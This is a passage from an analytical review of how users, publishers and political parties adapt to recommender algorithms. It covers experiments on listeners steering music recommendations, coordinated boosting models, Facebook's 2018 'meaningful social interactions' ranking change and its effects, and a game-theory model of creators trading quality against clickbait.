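Cen and colleagues tested both predictions on a music player they built. They recruited 750 people online and analysed 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player chose every song at random, so differences in behaviour could not come from differences in the recommendations.

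The researchers told half of the participants that an algorithm would learn their taste and recommend songs to them at the end, and the other half that the study was about what music people in general like. They asked everyone to behave in the first session as they would on a service such as Spotify. Before the second session, they divided the participants into three groups, again at random. They told one group that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to how long they spent on each song. The third group received no new information.

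| Comparison | Songs liked or disliked | Skips within five seconds | Average time per song | Variation in time per song |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told that likes matter, against told nothing | 2.9 more | no clear difference | no clear difference | smaller, but not significant |
| Told that listening time matters, against told nothing | 3.0 fewer | no clear difference | no clear difference | larger, but not significant |
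| Expecting recommendations, against not expecting them | 3.6 more | 3.0 more | shorter | smaller |

Participants who thought likes mattered most liked or disliked an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those who thought listening time mattered most. The paper's abstract gives this as a 1.9-fold difference, but the ratio of these averages is about 1.8.

The results for listening time are weaker. Someone who uses listening time to influence their recommendations should listen longer to songs they like and leave songs they dislike sooner, which increases the variation in listening time but not necessarily the average. The variation did increase, but the change was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

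People who expected recommendations moved through the songs quickly and rated more of them. Cen and colleagues interpret this as an effort to train the algorithm, since someone who only wanted to enjoy the session would have stayed on the songs they liked. Faster skipping gives people more songs to rate, but the conclusions were the same when the researchers counted ratings per song.

### Were participants just being helpful?

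People in experiments sometimes do what they think the researchers want, which psychologists call experimenter demand. Someone who hears that an algorithm pays attention to likes may press the like button to be cooperative. Cen and colleagues give several reasons why this cannot explain most of the results:

- Each participant saw only one of the two accounts of the study's purpose, and neither account revealed which actions the player recorded. Those who expected recommendations still used the other playback controls 6.9 more times, although nobody had mentioned these.
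- The description that emphasised listening time did not mention likes, yet it reduced them.
- Younger and older participants responded differently. Expecting recommendations added 5.6 fast skips among people under 35 and only 1.3 among older people, who instead increased their use of likes and the playback controls.

The first reason is the strongest. The second is less convincing, because a cooperative participant who hears that listening time now matters more could infer that likes matter less. Cen and colleagues also cite a change in listening-time variation among people told about likes. They call this change significant, but it was not significant in their own analysis.

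In theory, the description of the algorithm should matter most to people who expect recommendations from it, but the researchers found no clear sign that it did. They call this surprising and suggest that participants brought habits and beliefs from real music services. We would also expect this result if some people took the description as a hint about which buttons to use. The main evidence for strategic behaviour is therefore the effect of expecting recommendations.

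The choice of songs did not depend on what the listener did, so the experiment covers only one step of the feedback loop. It shows that people's beliefs about the algorithm affect their behaviour, but not what would happen if the algorithm then learned from the new behaviour.

### What people say they do elsewhere

After the experiment, participants said whether they ever try to "talk" to their own algorithms or "hide" things from them. About 47% reported clearly strategic behaviour, 28% reported none and the rest were unclear. Some avoided liking songs they enjoyed because they did not want a feed full of similar ones. Others used private browsing or kept several accounts, and one gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated in order to hear more punk.

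The 47% is a rough figure. The researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten sessions, and the share labelled strategic had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also gave examples of strategic behaviour, which may have prompted people to remember some.

In a separate survey of 100 people, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, found that 68 had deliberately interacted with something to influence their recommendations, and 62 had deliberately avoided interacting with something for the same reason. Neither sample represents the general population, but together they suggest that this behaviour is common.

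### Why a redesign can surprise the company

Strategic users can help a company as long as it keeps the same algorithm. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) illustrates this with a film site that recognises only three types of user: those who watch horror, those who watch comedy and those who watch anything. Suppose a user likes eight of the site's ten horror films and two of its ten comedies. If she clicks on every film she likes, the site will class her as someone who watches anything, show her both genres equally, and get a click half the time. If she ignores the comedies, the site will show her almost nothing but horror and get a click about 80% of the time, which is better for both of them.

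The problem comes when the company wants to change what it shows, for example by removing the horror films because they are too violent. It has no record of her clicking on a comedy, so it predicts that she will stop clicking altogether. But with those films gone, she would have no reason to avoid comedies and would click on two out of ten.

Cen and colleagues prove that such errors can reverse a decision, because a company may predict that a change will lose clicks when it would gain them. The prediction can be far off even when the new algorithm is almost identical to the old one and the company has a very detailed model of its users. The proofs do not establish how often these cases occur.

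Adding a new type of user to the model can also backfire. If the film site added a fourth type that matched the woman's selective clicks more closely, but gave that type a feed she liked less, her method would stop working. She might then switch to behaviour that earned the site fewer clicks than before.

Companies usually test a new algorithm on some of their users and compare engagement. But as Cen and colleagues point out in the 2024 paper, a rise in likes could mean that users are less satisfied with the new recommendations and are pressing the like button more often to correct them. Users also have to adapt to each redesign, so data collected before they adapt may be a poor predictor of their later behavior.

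A platform can respond by measuring behavior that users are not yet deliberately adjusting. Cen and colleagues imagine a social network that stops relying on likes and instead measures how long people pause on each post. Once users find out, they change how they scroll, and the network needs another signal. The 2023 paper calls this a "cat-and-mouse game" and cites studies of TikTok users who changed their scrolling after learning that it influenced their feed. But neither paper follows the process through several rounds, so we do not know whether it usually escalates. In the film example, neither side has much reason to escalate, because the user and the site both gain from better recommendations.

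The 2023 paper recommends designing algorithms that users have no reason to game and that guarantee them a minimum benefit. A platform might move towards this by offering a choice of algorithms or better ways to give feedback. Clicks would then reflect what people like more accurately.

### The cost of steering an engagement-maximising system

Steering recommendations is harder when the platform profits from habits that the user wants to resist. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, gives the example of someone who plays music while working. She wants calm music, but she is a fan of a singer whose songs distract her, and once they start she keeps listening. In Shirali's model, the deliberate part of her mind decides whether to start listening, and the impulsive part decides how long she continues.

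The algorithm maximises listening time. If the singer keeps a user listening for 30 minutes and calm music for 10, the user must refuse the singer more than two-thirds of the time to make calm music the better choice for the algorithm. Users are the leaders in this model and the algorithm is the follower, the reverse of the 2023 model. Shirali justifies this by arguing that modern platforms have enough data to work out users' habits and respond to them.

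Other listeners also affect how hard this is. At the start of a session, the algorithm has no information about what she wants this time, so it relies on what people in general do. If enough of them want the singer, refusing some of the time will not change its first choice, and she has to refuse every time to show that she is different. She gives up some enjoyment now for better recommendations later, which is worthwhile only if she looks far enough ahead. If the item she really wants gives a reward of B and the tempting one gives A, she needs to look more than B/(B − A) steps ahead.

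The same formula applies to the cat video. With rewards of 3 and 2, it gives 3/(3 − 2) = 3 videos, the point at which watching and skipping are equally rewarding. With rewards of 10 and 9, it gives 10. The closer the two rewards are, the more patience she needs, although she also loses less each time she gives in. A less patient user accepts the tempting item every time, and the algorithm keeps recommending it.

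Shirali shows that a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click to say "not this", can reduce the patience a user needs. The algorithm can use the click to infer what kind of user she is, so she no longer has to refuse the tempting item completely. If the rewards are again 10 and 9, the tempting item holds her attention twice as long, and the click takes away 0.5 points, she needs to look ahead only 6 steps instead of 10. The click helps less the longer the tempting item holds her attention. If it holds her attention ten times as long, the same formula gives 9.6 steps, because she still has to refuse the item about nine times out of ten.

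Shirali has no data on real users. He assumes that people know what is good for them and that the algorithm has accurate information about how they behave, and both assumptions probably make steering look easier than it is.

### How a group can rescue a minority taste

Recommendations depend on what other people do, so some users work together to change them. For example, TikTok users have organised to interact with posts about books by marginalised authors because they believe the algorithm suppresses these posts. Fedorova and colleagues analyse when such campaigns work.

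Their model is based on collaborative filtering, which predicts what one user will like from the ratings of others. The ratings form a grid with a row for each user and a column for each item. A platform sees only part of the grid, so it fills in the rest by assuming that a few patterns of taste explain most of it. This is called a low-rank approximation. In the model, the platform keeps only the patterns whose strength is above a cut-off. A higher cut-off represents a platform that can explore less.

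Suppose that 100 readers each give a popular book 5 points and have no interest in a niche book, while four other readers give the niche book 5 and have no interest in the popular one. The strength of each pattern, called its singular value, is the rating times the square root of the number of readers, so it is 50 for the majority and 10 for the minority. If the cut-off is 15, the platform discards the minority's pattern. It then predicts that the four readers will like nothing and shows them the popular book by default.

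Now suppose that some of the majority boost the niche book by rating it 3, although they do not want to read it.

| Majority readers who boost | Strength of the weaker pattern | What the four minority readers see |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | popular book |
| 10 | 13.4 | popular book |
| 50 | 17.2 | niche book |
| 100 | 8.5 | popular book |

With 50 boosters, the platform keeps both patterns and everyone sees the book they prefer. The boosters still see the popular book because they rated it higher. With 100, the campaign fails, and the weaker pattern ends up weaker than it was at the start. Everyone who likes the popular book has now rated the niche one too, so the platform treats the two books as appealing to much the same people.

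Fedorova and colleagues prove that boosting works under certain conditions. The boost must be large enough to lift the minority pattern above the cut-off. It must also be smaller than any booster's rating of their own favourite, because otherwise the platform may start recommending the niche item to the boosters. These conditions are harder to meet when the boosters all like the same popular items. They are also cautious, and do not cover the successful case in the table, although direct calculation shows that boosting works there. Members of the minority who like something other than the boosted item gain nothing.

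### The Goodreads test

The researchers also simulated a campaign with data from Goodreads, a site where readers keep track of books. They trained a small language model on the histories of 85,238 users to pick, from a list of four books, two that a reader would want to add to their shelf. The model did well on popular books, but when choosing between niche and popular books, it mostly recommended the popular ones, even to readers who had added the niche ones to their shelves.

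They then picked ten rarely recommended authors and altered the training data to simulate a campaign joined by 80% of the readers of the most popular books. Each participant added one of the ten authors' new books to their shelf and interacted with older books by one, three or seven of the authors. Before the campaign, the model recommended the authors' new books to between 7% and 58% of the test readers who had actually shelved them. Afterwards, the figure was at least 90% for every author.

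The effect is large, but only 10 to 26 test readers had shelved each author's book, and few real campaigns could recruit 80% of a mainstream audience. Fedorova and colleagues expect that smaller groups would also succeed, but did not test this. They report that overall accuracy fell by no more than 0.2%. However, their measure counts a recommendation as at least partly correct if one of the two chosen books is right, which random guessing would achieve five times in six. It could easily miss readers who now receive boosted books they do not want.

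In the survey, 32 of the 100 people had tried to influence what other users saw, either by interacting with something or by deliberately not interacting with it. Of the 20 who had interacted, 16 described promoting sources they liked or supported. Those who avoided interacting often wanted to limit the spread of political or harmful posts. Most of this seems to be individual rather than organised effort.

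### When protest helps the platform, and when it becomes manipulation

Fedorova and colleagues show that boosting can benefit the platform, even though users may see it as resistance. A successful campaign makes recommendations more accurate, which helps a company that cares about accuracy, and the boosts themselves count as engagement for a company that cares about that. In the table, 50 boosters add 150 points, and the failed campaign by all 100 adds 300. A company that sells advertising against engagement therefore gains whether or not the protest works, and has little reason to fix what users are protesting. The model leaves out the time boosters spend and any harm that insincere ratings do to the company's data.

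It also covers only one round, so the platform never reacts. A real platform might start to give less weight to sudden bursts of likes, and organisers would then have to make their boosts look more natural.

Fake accounts could have the same effect with fewer participants. In the example, 14 accounts that rate only the niche book, at 3 points each, would lift its pattern just above the cut-off, because they do not share the majority's taste for the popular book. Fedorova and colleagues mention bots and coordinated negative reviews as further uses for their model but do not analyse them. Boosting an item helps readers who want it but are not getting it. If nobody wants the item, a successful campaign only displaces something better. A platform would need to know what people really like to tell these cases apart, and insincere ratings make that harder to learn.

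## Facebook's 2018 ranking change and the publishers and parties that adapted to it

Publishers and political parties have more at stake in a ranking than most users do, because their income or votes can depend on how many people see their posts. In January 2018, Facebook changed the ranking of its News Feed, the personalised stream of posts where people spend most of their time on the site. By 2019, the company's own researchers had reported that publishers and parties had changed what they posted. Much of the evidence comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed in 2021. Hagey and Horwitz used those documents to describe the ranking change in their Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*.

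### What the new metric rewarded

Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook fell during 2017, and for years people had been writing fewer posts about their own lives. Staff never worked out exactly what caused the decline, but they suspected that video and other professional content was part of it. They feared that people would eventually stop using the site.

Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg publicly presented the change as a sacrifice for users' well-being. He cited research that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with friends, and he predicted that users would spend less time on Facebook. Hagey and Horwitz found in memos and training videos that Facebook also wanted to reverse the fall in engagement.

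Facebook called its new target metric "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned one point. A reaction emoji, a reshare without added text or a reply to an invitation earned five. A significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Multipliers adjusted the points according to whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Reactions had already counted five times as much as likes since 2017, according to *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merril and Oremus, 2021).

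Two invented posts show what this scale favours, leaving out the multipliers.

| | Recipe | Attack on a politician |
|---|---|---|
| Likes (1 point each) | 1,000 | 200 |
| Reaction emojis (5 points) | 40 | 150 |
| Reshares without text (5 points) | 10 | 60 |
| Significant comments (30 points) | 10 | 120 |
| Total interactions | 1,060 | 530 |
| Total points | 1,550 | 4,850 |

The attack gets half as many interactions as the recipe but about three times as many points. Comments provide 3,600 of the attack's points, and an angry comment earns as many points as a friendly one.

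Publishers could learn how the change might affect them from Facebook's public announcement, which Gruen and Townes quote in *Facebook Friends?*. The announcement warned that pages could lose the most reach if people generally didn't react to their posts or comment on them.

### How the loop works

Suppose a party publishes a policy proposal and an attack on a rival. More people comment on the attack, so Facebook shows posts like it to more people. The party's staff look at the figures and write more attacks. Users then see more attacks and comment on them, which gives Facebook more data linking attacks with comments. When engineers retrain the system on this data, it can predict a higher chance that the next attack will draw comments.

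Retraining changes the system's predictions but not the points, which Facebook's employees set. In game-theory terms, Facebook was the leader and the publishers and parties were followers. Some employees had anticipated part of the response. The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight* quotes a staff warning that giving reactions extra weight could favour controversial posts and let in more clickbait.

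The loop could also become an arms race. Space in the feed is limited, so if one party gains reach by attacking its rivals, they have a reason to attack too, and if they all do, none may gain much. Mainstream parties in several European countries complained to Facebook about an incentive to engage in attack politics. But the documents do not show whether the parties were responding to each other or each responding separately to the ranking.

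By Facebook's own measures, the change largely worked. Time on the site fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, while tests in August 2018 showed that comments were declining more slowly and the number of daily users had mostly improved. But many users surveyed that summer said their feeds had become worse.

### What publishers and parties told Facebook

In autumn 2018, Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that its ranking rewarded divisive posts. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that white people say, which got 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many commenters criticised BuzzFeed or argued with each other about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles about animals and self-care had trouble reaching an audience. Peretti said that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". He had a commercial reason to complain,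 as BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year, but his complaint also reflected badly on his own company.

The best-known figure comes from an internal Facebook report from April 2019, in which two researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated it had shifted from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative. The team explicitly attributed the shift to the new ranking. The report did not name the party, so nobody outside Facebook can check the estimate against the party's posts.

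Dominik Batorski, who founded a social media analytics firm, looked for a similar change in public data from the official pages of Poland's major parties. He found that negative posts were more likely to be among the most shared after 2018, whereas a mixture of positive and negative posts had done well before, according to a Washington Post report republished by Stars and Stripes (2021). This supports the claim that the ranking rewarded negative posts. But Civic Platform, the main opposition party, had already become more negative in 2015, after losing elections, and the governing Law and Justice party became more positive after 2018.

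The official pages of the two largest parties therefore do not match the 80% figure. The figure may have come from a smaller party, or the attacks may have appeared elsewhere. Batorski noted that much of the parties' online fighting took place on unofficial pages, and that the attacks on LGBT "ideology" from Law and Justice's recent campaigns had not appeared on its main account.

Parties in Spain told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and that they tried to avoid such attacks but ended up using them because they worked. The researchers heard similar complaints in Taiwan and India. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a security firm's finding that insults and threats on Facebook pages about Spanish politics rose by 43% in 15 months. That period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, before the ranking change, so the political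 conflict could account for much of the rise.

Given the complaints from several countries, at least some parties probably changed their posts deliberately. The complaints are not enough to establish how many did so, or whether political posts as a whole became more negative. Parties also have reason to blame a platform for tactics they chose themselves.

### The fixes that staff proposed

Facebook's data scientists blamed much of the problem on reshares, which contained unusually high levels of misinformation and abuse. In April 2019, one of them proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who are not friends or followers of the original author.

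Later, staff focused on "downstream MSI", the part of the ranking that gave a post extra weight if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. For example, suppose a post is predicted to earn 2 points from a user's own response and another 20 from people who would see it later in the chain. If downstream points count in full, it ranks above a post predicted to earn 10 points from the user and none afterwards, but if they don't count, it ranks below. Downstream MSI could therefore fill a user's feed with posts chosen more for other people's likely reactions than for the user's own.

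Early tests suggested that reducing this weight for civic and health information also reduced false content, and Facebook made the change for those subjects in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, then proposed extending it. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but would not launch it if it significantly reduced MSI.

This condition made the fix very hard to approve, because Facebook was using the metric to decide whether to rely less on it. If provocative posts earn many points, showing fewer of them will usually lower the score, even if users are better off.

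The angry emoji was easier to change, and Facebook gradually reduced its weight from five points to zero by October 2020. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that users then saw less misinformation and disturbing content and were just as active. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that the original weight had applied to all the reaction emojis and that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry". The scale therefore did not favour anger over affection. Removing the angry emoji's points left the larger reward for comments in place. If all 150 reactions to the attack in the table were angry, the attack would still score 4,100 points after the change, far more than the recipe.

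### Facebook's defence

Facebook replied in a 2021 memo to staff, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, that a ranking change could not be the source of the world's divisions. The company argued that polarisation began rising in the United States decades before social media and had fallen in some countries where social media was popular. It added that polarising content also spreads on private messaging apps, which don't rank content.

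These are good arguments against blaming Facebook for polarisation in general, but they do not address the narrower complaint that the ranking gave publishers and parties a reason to post more provocative material. Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president of engineering, came close to accepting it when he told the Wall Street Journal that people will find ways to exploit any such optimisation.

### The study of local American parties

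Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah (2022), in *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties*, looked for effects of the change in the United States by comparing engagement with the Facebook pages of more than a thousand local Republican and Democratic parties. Kissell (2022), in *New research shows Facebook algorithm change may have helped boost visibility*, reports how many times people shared the parties' posts.

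| Period | Republican shares | Democratic shares |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 2018 | 150,862 | 222,297 |
| January to June 2019 | 1,684,586 | 800,659 |

Shares of Republican posts rose about elevenfold, while shares of Democratic posts rose less than fourfold, even though Democratic parties posted more often. A statistical search for the date of the change pointed to autumn 2018. Reuning and colleagues linked the change to the ranking details in the leaked documents, but it came several months after Facebook announced MSI and close to the midterm elections.

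Meta, formerly Facebook, called the findings "implausible". According to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*, the company attributed the trend to a divisive election cycle and said that MSI had reduced the reach of public pages, including those of parties. The researchers found no similar rise on Twitter, which counts against the election as the full explanation, although the two sites had different users.

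A ranking can also reduce political content overall while favouring some of it. Michigan Public (2023) reports that, in a study during the 2020 election, Facebook's ranked feed contained less political content than a chronological feed, but also less moderate content. Still, Reuning and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot identify the cause without access to the algorithm. They also measured only how people responded to the parties' posts, so their study does not show whether the parties changed what they wrote.

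### How much reach publishers lost

News publishers expected the 2018 change to cut their traffic, and some reported severe losses. Chiou and Tucker (2025), in *Algorithms and Online News*, compared visits to 136 news sites from Facebook with visits from Twitter, which had not changed its algorithm. They found that promoting posts by friends and family had no measurable effect on visits from Facebook. But their data ended in March 2018, two months after the change, and the estimate's margin of error ranged from a fall of about 19% to a rise of about 14%.

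An earlier update, in December 2017, had a clearer effect. It demoted "engagement bait", such as posts that openly ask people to like or share them. Visits from Facebook then fell by about 14% relative to visits from Twitter, although this result was only weakly significant. (The paper also gives a figure of 24%, which appears to be an arithmetic error.) Newer sites lost more, and sites that were better at attracting traffic from search engines recovered sooner. This suggests that some publishers can adapt better than others, even when a platform is trying to stop them from gaming its ranking.

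The effects of the January change also varied between publishers. Gruen and Townes found that changes in visitors from Facebook at eight nonprofit news organisations ranged from a fall of about 30% to a rise of about 54%. Many publishers had little choice but to keep using Facebook. The Reuters Institute's *Private Sector News, Social Media Distribution, and Algorithm Change*, based on interviews at 12 European newspapers and broadcasters, found that they still focused their social media work on Facebook despite their frustration with it.

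### What spread, and what publishers wrote

Nieman Lab's *One year in, Facebook's big algorithm change* (2019) described data on popular news a year after the change. Engagement in early 2019 was 50% higher than in 2018, and "angry" was the top reaction to political stories. The article noted that such stories might have done just as well under the old ranking.

Shaw (2025), in *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement*, used Meta's records of which links people saw and shared, grouped by users' politics, to estimate how much more likely a shared article was to reach people with similar politics than people with different politics. This advantage more than doubled at the time of Facebook's 2018 ranking change. Users who saw news from outlets that matched their politics also became more likely to share it, and less reliable outlets gained engagement relative to more reliable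 ones.

Shaw attributes these shifts to the new ranking. Facebook introduced another update at the same time, meant to favour trusted sources, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. But that update should have helped reliable outlets, so it cannot easily explain why they lost ground. The study is fairly strong evidence that the ranking change affected which news spread, but it does not measure whether outlets wrote different stories.

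In July 2022, Facebook announced that it had reduced political content in users' feeds. This change, in the opposite direction from the earlier one, provides the most direct evidence about what publishers write. *Platforms as Editors* (Shen, 2025) compared newspapers' Facebook posts with the print headlines for the same articles. It measured political slant by whether Democrats or Republicans in Congress used the same phrases more often.

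Before the announcement, each point of slant in a print headline, in either direction, was associated with a 0.71-point larger difference between the headline and the Facebook post. Over the next three weeks, this figure fell to 0.41. Average views per post fell by about 27%, but the proportion of viewers who commented or shared did not detectably change, so the newspapers were probably not reacting to a change in readers' tastes. They published about as many posts as before, and the posts' emotional tone stayed the same.

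Shen suggests that rewriting headlines for Facebook had become less worthwhile because fewer people would see the result. The timing fits this explanation well, but the posts did not necessarily become more moderate. In another of his regressions, posts about stories with strongly slanted print headlines became more slanted relative to other posts. Newspapers seem to have gone back to using their print wording, whether or not it was neutral.

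The measure of slant is also crude. In Shen's example, a New York Times post about a Republican plan to "repeal the Affordable Care Act" scores as strongly left-leaning, while the print headline, about "dismantling the Care Act", scores as neutral. Many readers would find the print headline at least as critical. Shen estimates that changes to the algorithm could remove about 90% of the slant newspapers add online, but this estimate comes from a model built on the same measure, so it is much less certain than the finding that newsrooms reacted within weeks.

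Publishers can also adapt in ways that many readers would welcome. In *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook*, Garz and Szucs studied two Facebook updates from 2013 and 2014 that showed users more high-quality news. Afterwards, each outlet's political viewpoints became less concentrated, by about half a standard deviation on their measures.

It is reasonable to conclude that Facebook's ranking affects what publishers post, and that the 2018 change made provocative posts more rewarding. The change probably pushed some publishers and parties to produce more of them. There is no good estimate of the size of this effect, and the claim that the change made whole societies more polarised is unproven.

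### From less political content to more

In August 2021, Facebook said it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts, a change similar to the fix Zuckerberg had declined to apply widely the year before. Backstrom said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the disadvantages of relying on engagement had come to outweigh the benefits.

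Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025), in *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, trace what followed:

- In February 2021, Facebook announced its first tests of showing less political content.
- By July 2022, Meta had extended the reduction to users worldwide.
- In April 2023, it made further changes, including one to stop several political posts from appearing in a row.
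- In August 2023, it blocked news in Canada altogether.
- In 2024, it removed the News tab.
- In January 2025, it announced that it would stop demoting political and civic content, and it relaxed its moderation rules.

Talaga and colleagues analysed 5.2 million posts from 40 American news organisations. Reactions to these posts fell by about 78% between 2021 and 2024, while reactions to pages run by shops, sports leagues and other non-news organisations rose by the same percentage. Low-quality news outlets lost the most, but high-quality ones lost heavily too. So when Facebook reduced the reward for provocative political posts, careful reporting also lost much of its audience there.

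The publishers did not post less often as their reach declined, which is not surprising, since sharing an article they have already written takes very little effort. Talaga and colleagues counted posts and reactions but did not study the wording, so they could not have detected the kind of change Shen found.

After the policy ended, average reactions per news post rose from 633 to 1,193, but only low- and medium-quality outlets saw an increase. Talaga and colleagues estimate that it began on 9 December 2024, about a month before Meta's announcement, although the margin of error extends to 12 January. The presidential election and the start of Donald Trump's second term may also have contributed. The data end on 13 February 2025, too soon to tell whether the rise lasted or whether publishers went back to writing more provocative posts.

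## Creators who compete with both quality and clickbait

Under Facebook's 2018 ranking, a publisher could earn more points by doing better journalism or by being more provocative. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models this choice as a game to study how creators divide their effort when their rivals have the same two options.

In the model, quality is effort that raises engagement and also benefits users, such as checking facts. Gaming is effort that raises engagement but makes the content worse for users, such as using sensational wording. A single post can have a lot of both. On Twitter, for example, people might retweet a post because it was good, or because it was offensive and they wanted to add a comment. The site's ranking counted both kinds of retweet the same way.

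### The rules of the game

Three formulas describe the simplest version:

user's utility = quality − gaming/t + a

engagement = quality + gaming

creator's cost = quality + γ × gaming

The parameter t is the user's tolerance for gaming, and a is the value to the user of content made with no effort, relative to doing something else, which is worth 0. The cost of gaming, γ, is less than 1, so raising engagement always takes less effort through gaming than through improving quality.

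The game has four stages:

1. Each creator chooses the quality and gaming of one piece of content, without seeing what the others choose.
2. A user arrives. The creators know how tolerance varies among users, but not how tolerant this one is.
3. The platform, which does know, rules out anything that would give the user negative utility. It shows the highest-scoring item that remains and breaks ties at random.
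4. The user consumes the item if its utility is at least 0.

A creator gains 1 if the user consumes her content, and she pays her costs whether or not this happens.

The fourth stage assumes that users can judge an item before they consume it. This is a strange assumption for clickbait, which works because readers can't tell from the headline what they will get. Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge the simplification. For a video site that ranks by clicks, they suggest a more plausible interpretation, in which the last stage is the user's decision whether to quit the site.

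### Two creators under three rankings

Suppose there are two creators, gaming is free and every user has a tolerance of 1. Content with quality x and gaming g then costs x to make, produces engagement of x + g, and gives the user a utility of x − g + a, where a > 0.

Under engagement ranking, a creator with quality x can raise her gaming to x + a before users refuse her content. Because gaming takes no effort, she has no reason to stop earlier. Her engagement is then 2x + a, so the creator with the higher quality wins.

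If a creator's rival picks a quality uniformly at random between 0 and 1, her chance of winning with quality x is x. Quality x also costs her x, so her expected profit is 0 for any quality in that range, and above 1 she would lose money. Picking at random from the same range is therefore a best response, so it is an equilibrium for both creators to do this. The user's utility is always 0, because gaming cancels out both the quality and *a*.

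Under quality ranking, only x counts. The creators choose quality in the same random way, and the better of two such choices averages 2/3. Gaming now earns creators nothing but doesn't reduce their payoff either, so we have to assume they don't do it. Even a tiny reduction would justify this assumption. The user's utility then averages a + 2/3. Under random ranking, neither kind of effort earns anything, so creators make none and the user gets a.

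| Ranking | Average quality seen | Average gaming seen | Average engagement | User's average utility | Each creator's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 2/3 | 2/3 + a | 4/3 + a | 0 | 0 |
| Quality | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | a + 2/3 | 0 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 | a | 1/2 |

The general formulas in *Clickbait vs. Quality* give the same results. They also correct a detail in the paper's two-creator example, in which gaming costs 0.1 per unit and a is 0.5. The paper describes quality and gaming as uniformly distributed, but under its formulas each creator has a small chance (5% if tolerance is 1) of choosing zero quality.

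Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking is worse for users than random ranking whenever all users have the same tolerance and a is above 0. If a is 0 or less, users get no benefit from either ranking. When tolerance varies, engagement ranking can be better or worse than random.

### The outbidding cycle

Now suppose the creators take turns instead of choosing at random, and each picks the best response to the other's latest quality, in steps of 0.1.

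| Rival's quality | Profit from outbidding by 0.1 | Profit from choosing 0 | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.5, from a tie | 0.1 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 or 1 |

Quality climbs from 0.1 to 0.9 as the creators try to outdo each other. The creator who moves next would gain nothing by going to 1, so suppose she drops to 0. Her rival no longer needs 0.9 to win and cuts quality to 0.1, and the climb restarts. Unlike Richardson's two nations, each creator backs off once winning would bring no net gain.

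No fixed pair of choices can be an equilibrium. If the two creators are tied below 1, either can win by adding a little quality. If one is ahead, she can save money by moving closer to her rival while staying just in front. If they are tied at 1 or above, both lose money and either would do better by dropping to 0. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) proves that fixed choices also fail in a broader model without gaming, where each user sees the item that suits them best. An equilibrium exists only if creators randomise, so that a rival can't stay just ahead of them.

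In the random equilibrium, each creator spends an average of 0.5 and wins half the time. They would also win half the time if neither spent anything, so the arms race leaves their relative standing unchanged. The spending at least benefits users under quality ranking, but under engagement ranking it benefits the platform instead.

### Why quality and gaming rise together

In the example, gaming under engagement ranking is always x + a, so the best content also has the most clickbait. Users put up with more gaming when the content is better, and a creator who wants to win uses all of that extra tolerance. Immorlica and colleagues prove that gaming and quality rise together in every equilibrium if gaming costs something and all users have the same tolerance. If tolerance varies, the pattern holds among items aimed at the same kind of user, but not necessarily across the whole platform.

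They looked for this pattern in an existing survey of 1,730 Twitter users, who answered questions about the top ten tweets in their personalised feed and in a chronological one. They measured gaming by how angry the author seemed to the reader, from 0 to 4, and quality by the number of likes. The table gives the rank correlation between the two, which would be 1 if angrier tweets always had more likes and 0 if there were no relationship.

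| Feed | All tweets | Political tweets | Other tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 0.131 | 0.092 | 0.048 |
| Chronological | 0.086 | 0.138 | 0.004 |

All the correlations are positive, and all except the last are statistically significant, but they are weak. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that different readers may have used the anger scale differently. In the personalised feed, the correlation for all tweets is higher than for either group alone. Part of that correlation may therefore come from political tweets being both angrier and more popular than other tweets.

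The larger problem is that likes are themselves a form of engagement. If anger attracts likes, the correlation would be positive even if angry tweets were no better than calm ones, so the result is consistent with the model but would not test its central claim about quality. Anger is also a doubtful measure of gaming, since an author may have good reason to be angry.

### Why costlier clickbait can lower quality

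Immorlica and colleagues prove that when users have equal tolerance, the average quality they consume falls as gaming becomes harder, that is, as γ rises towards 1. The formulas give these figures for two creators, with a at 0.5 and tolerance at 1.

| Cost of a unit of gaming (γ) | Average quality seen | Average gaming seen | User's average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 1.17 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.00 |
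| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

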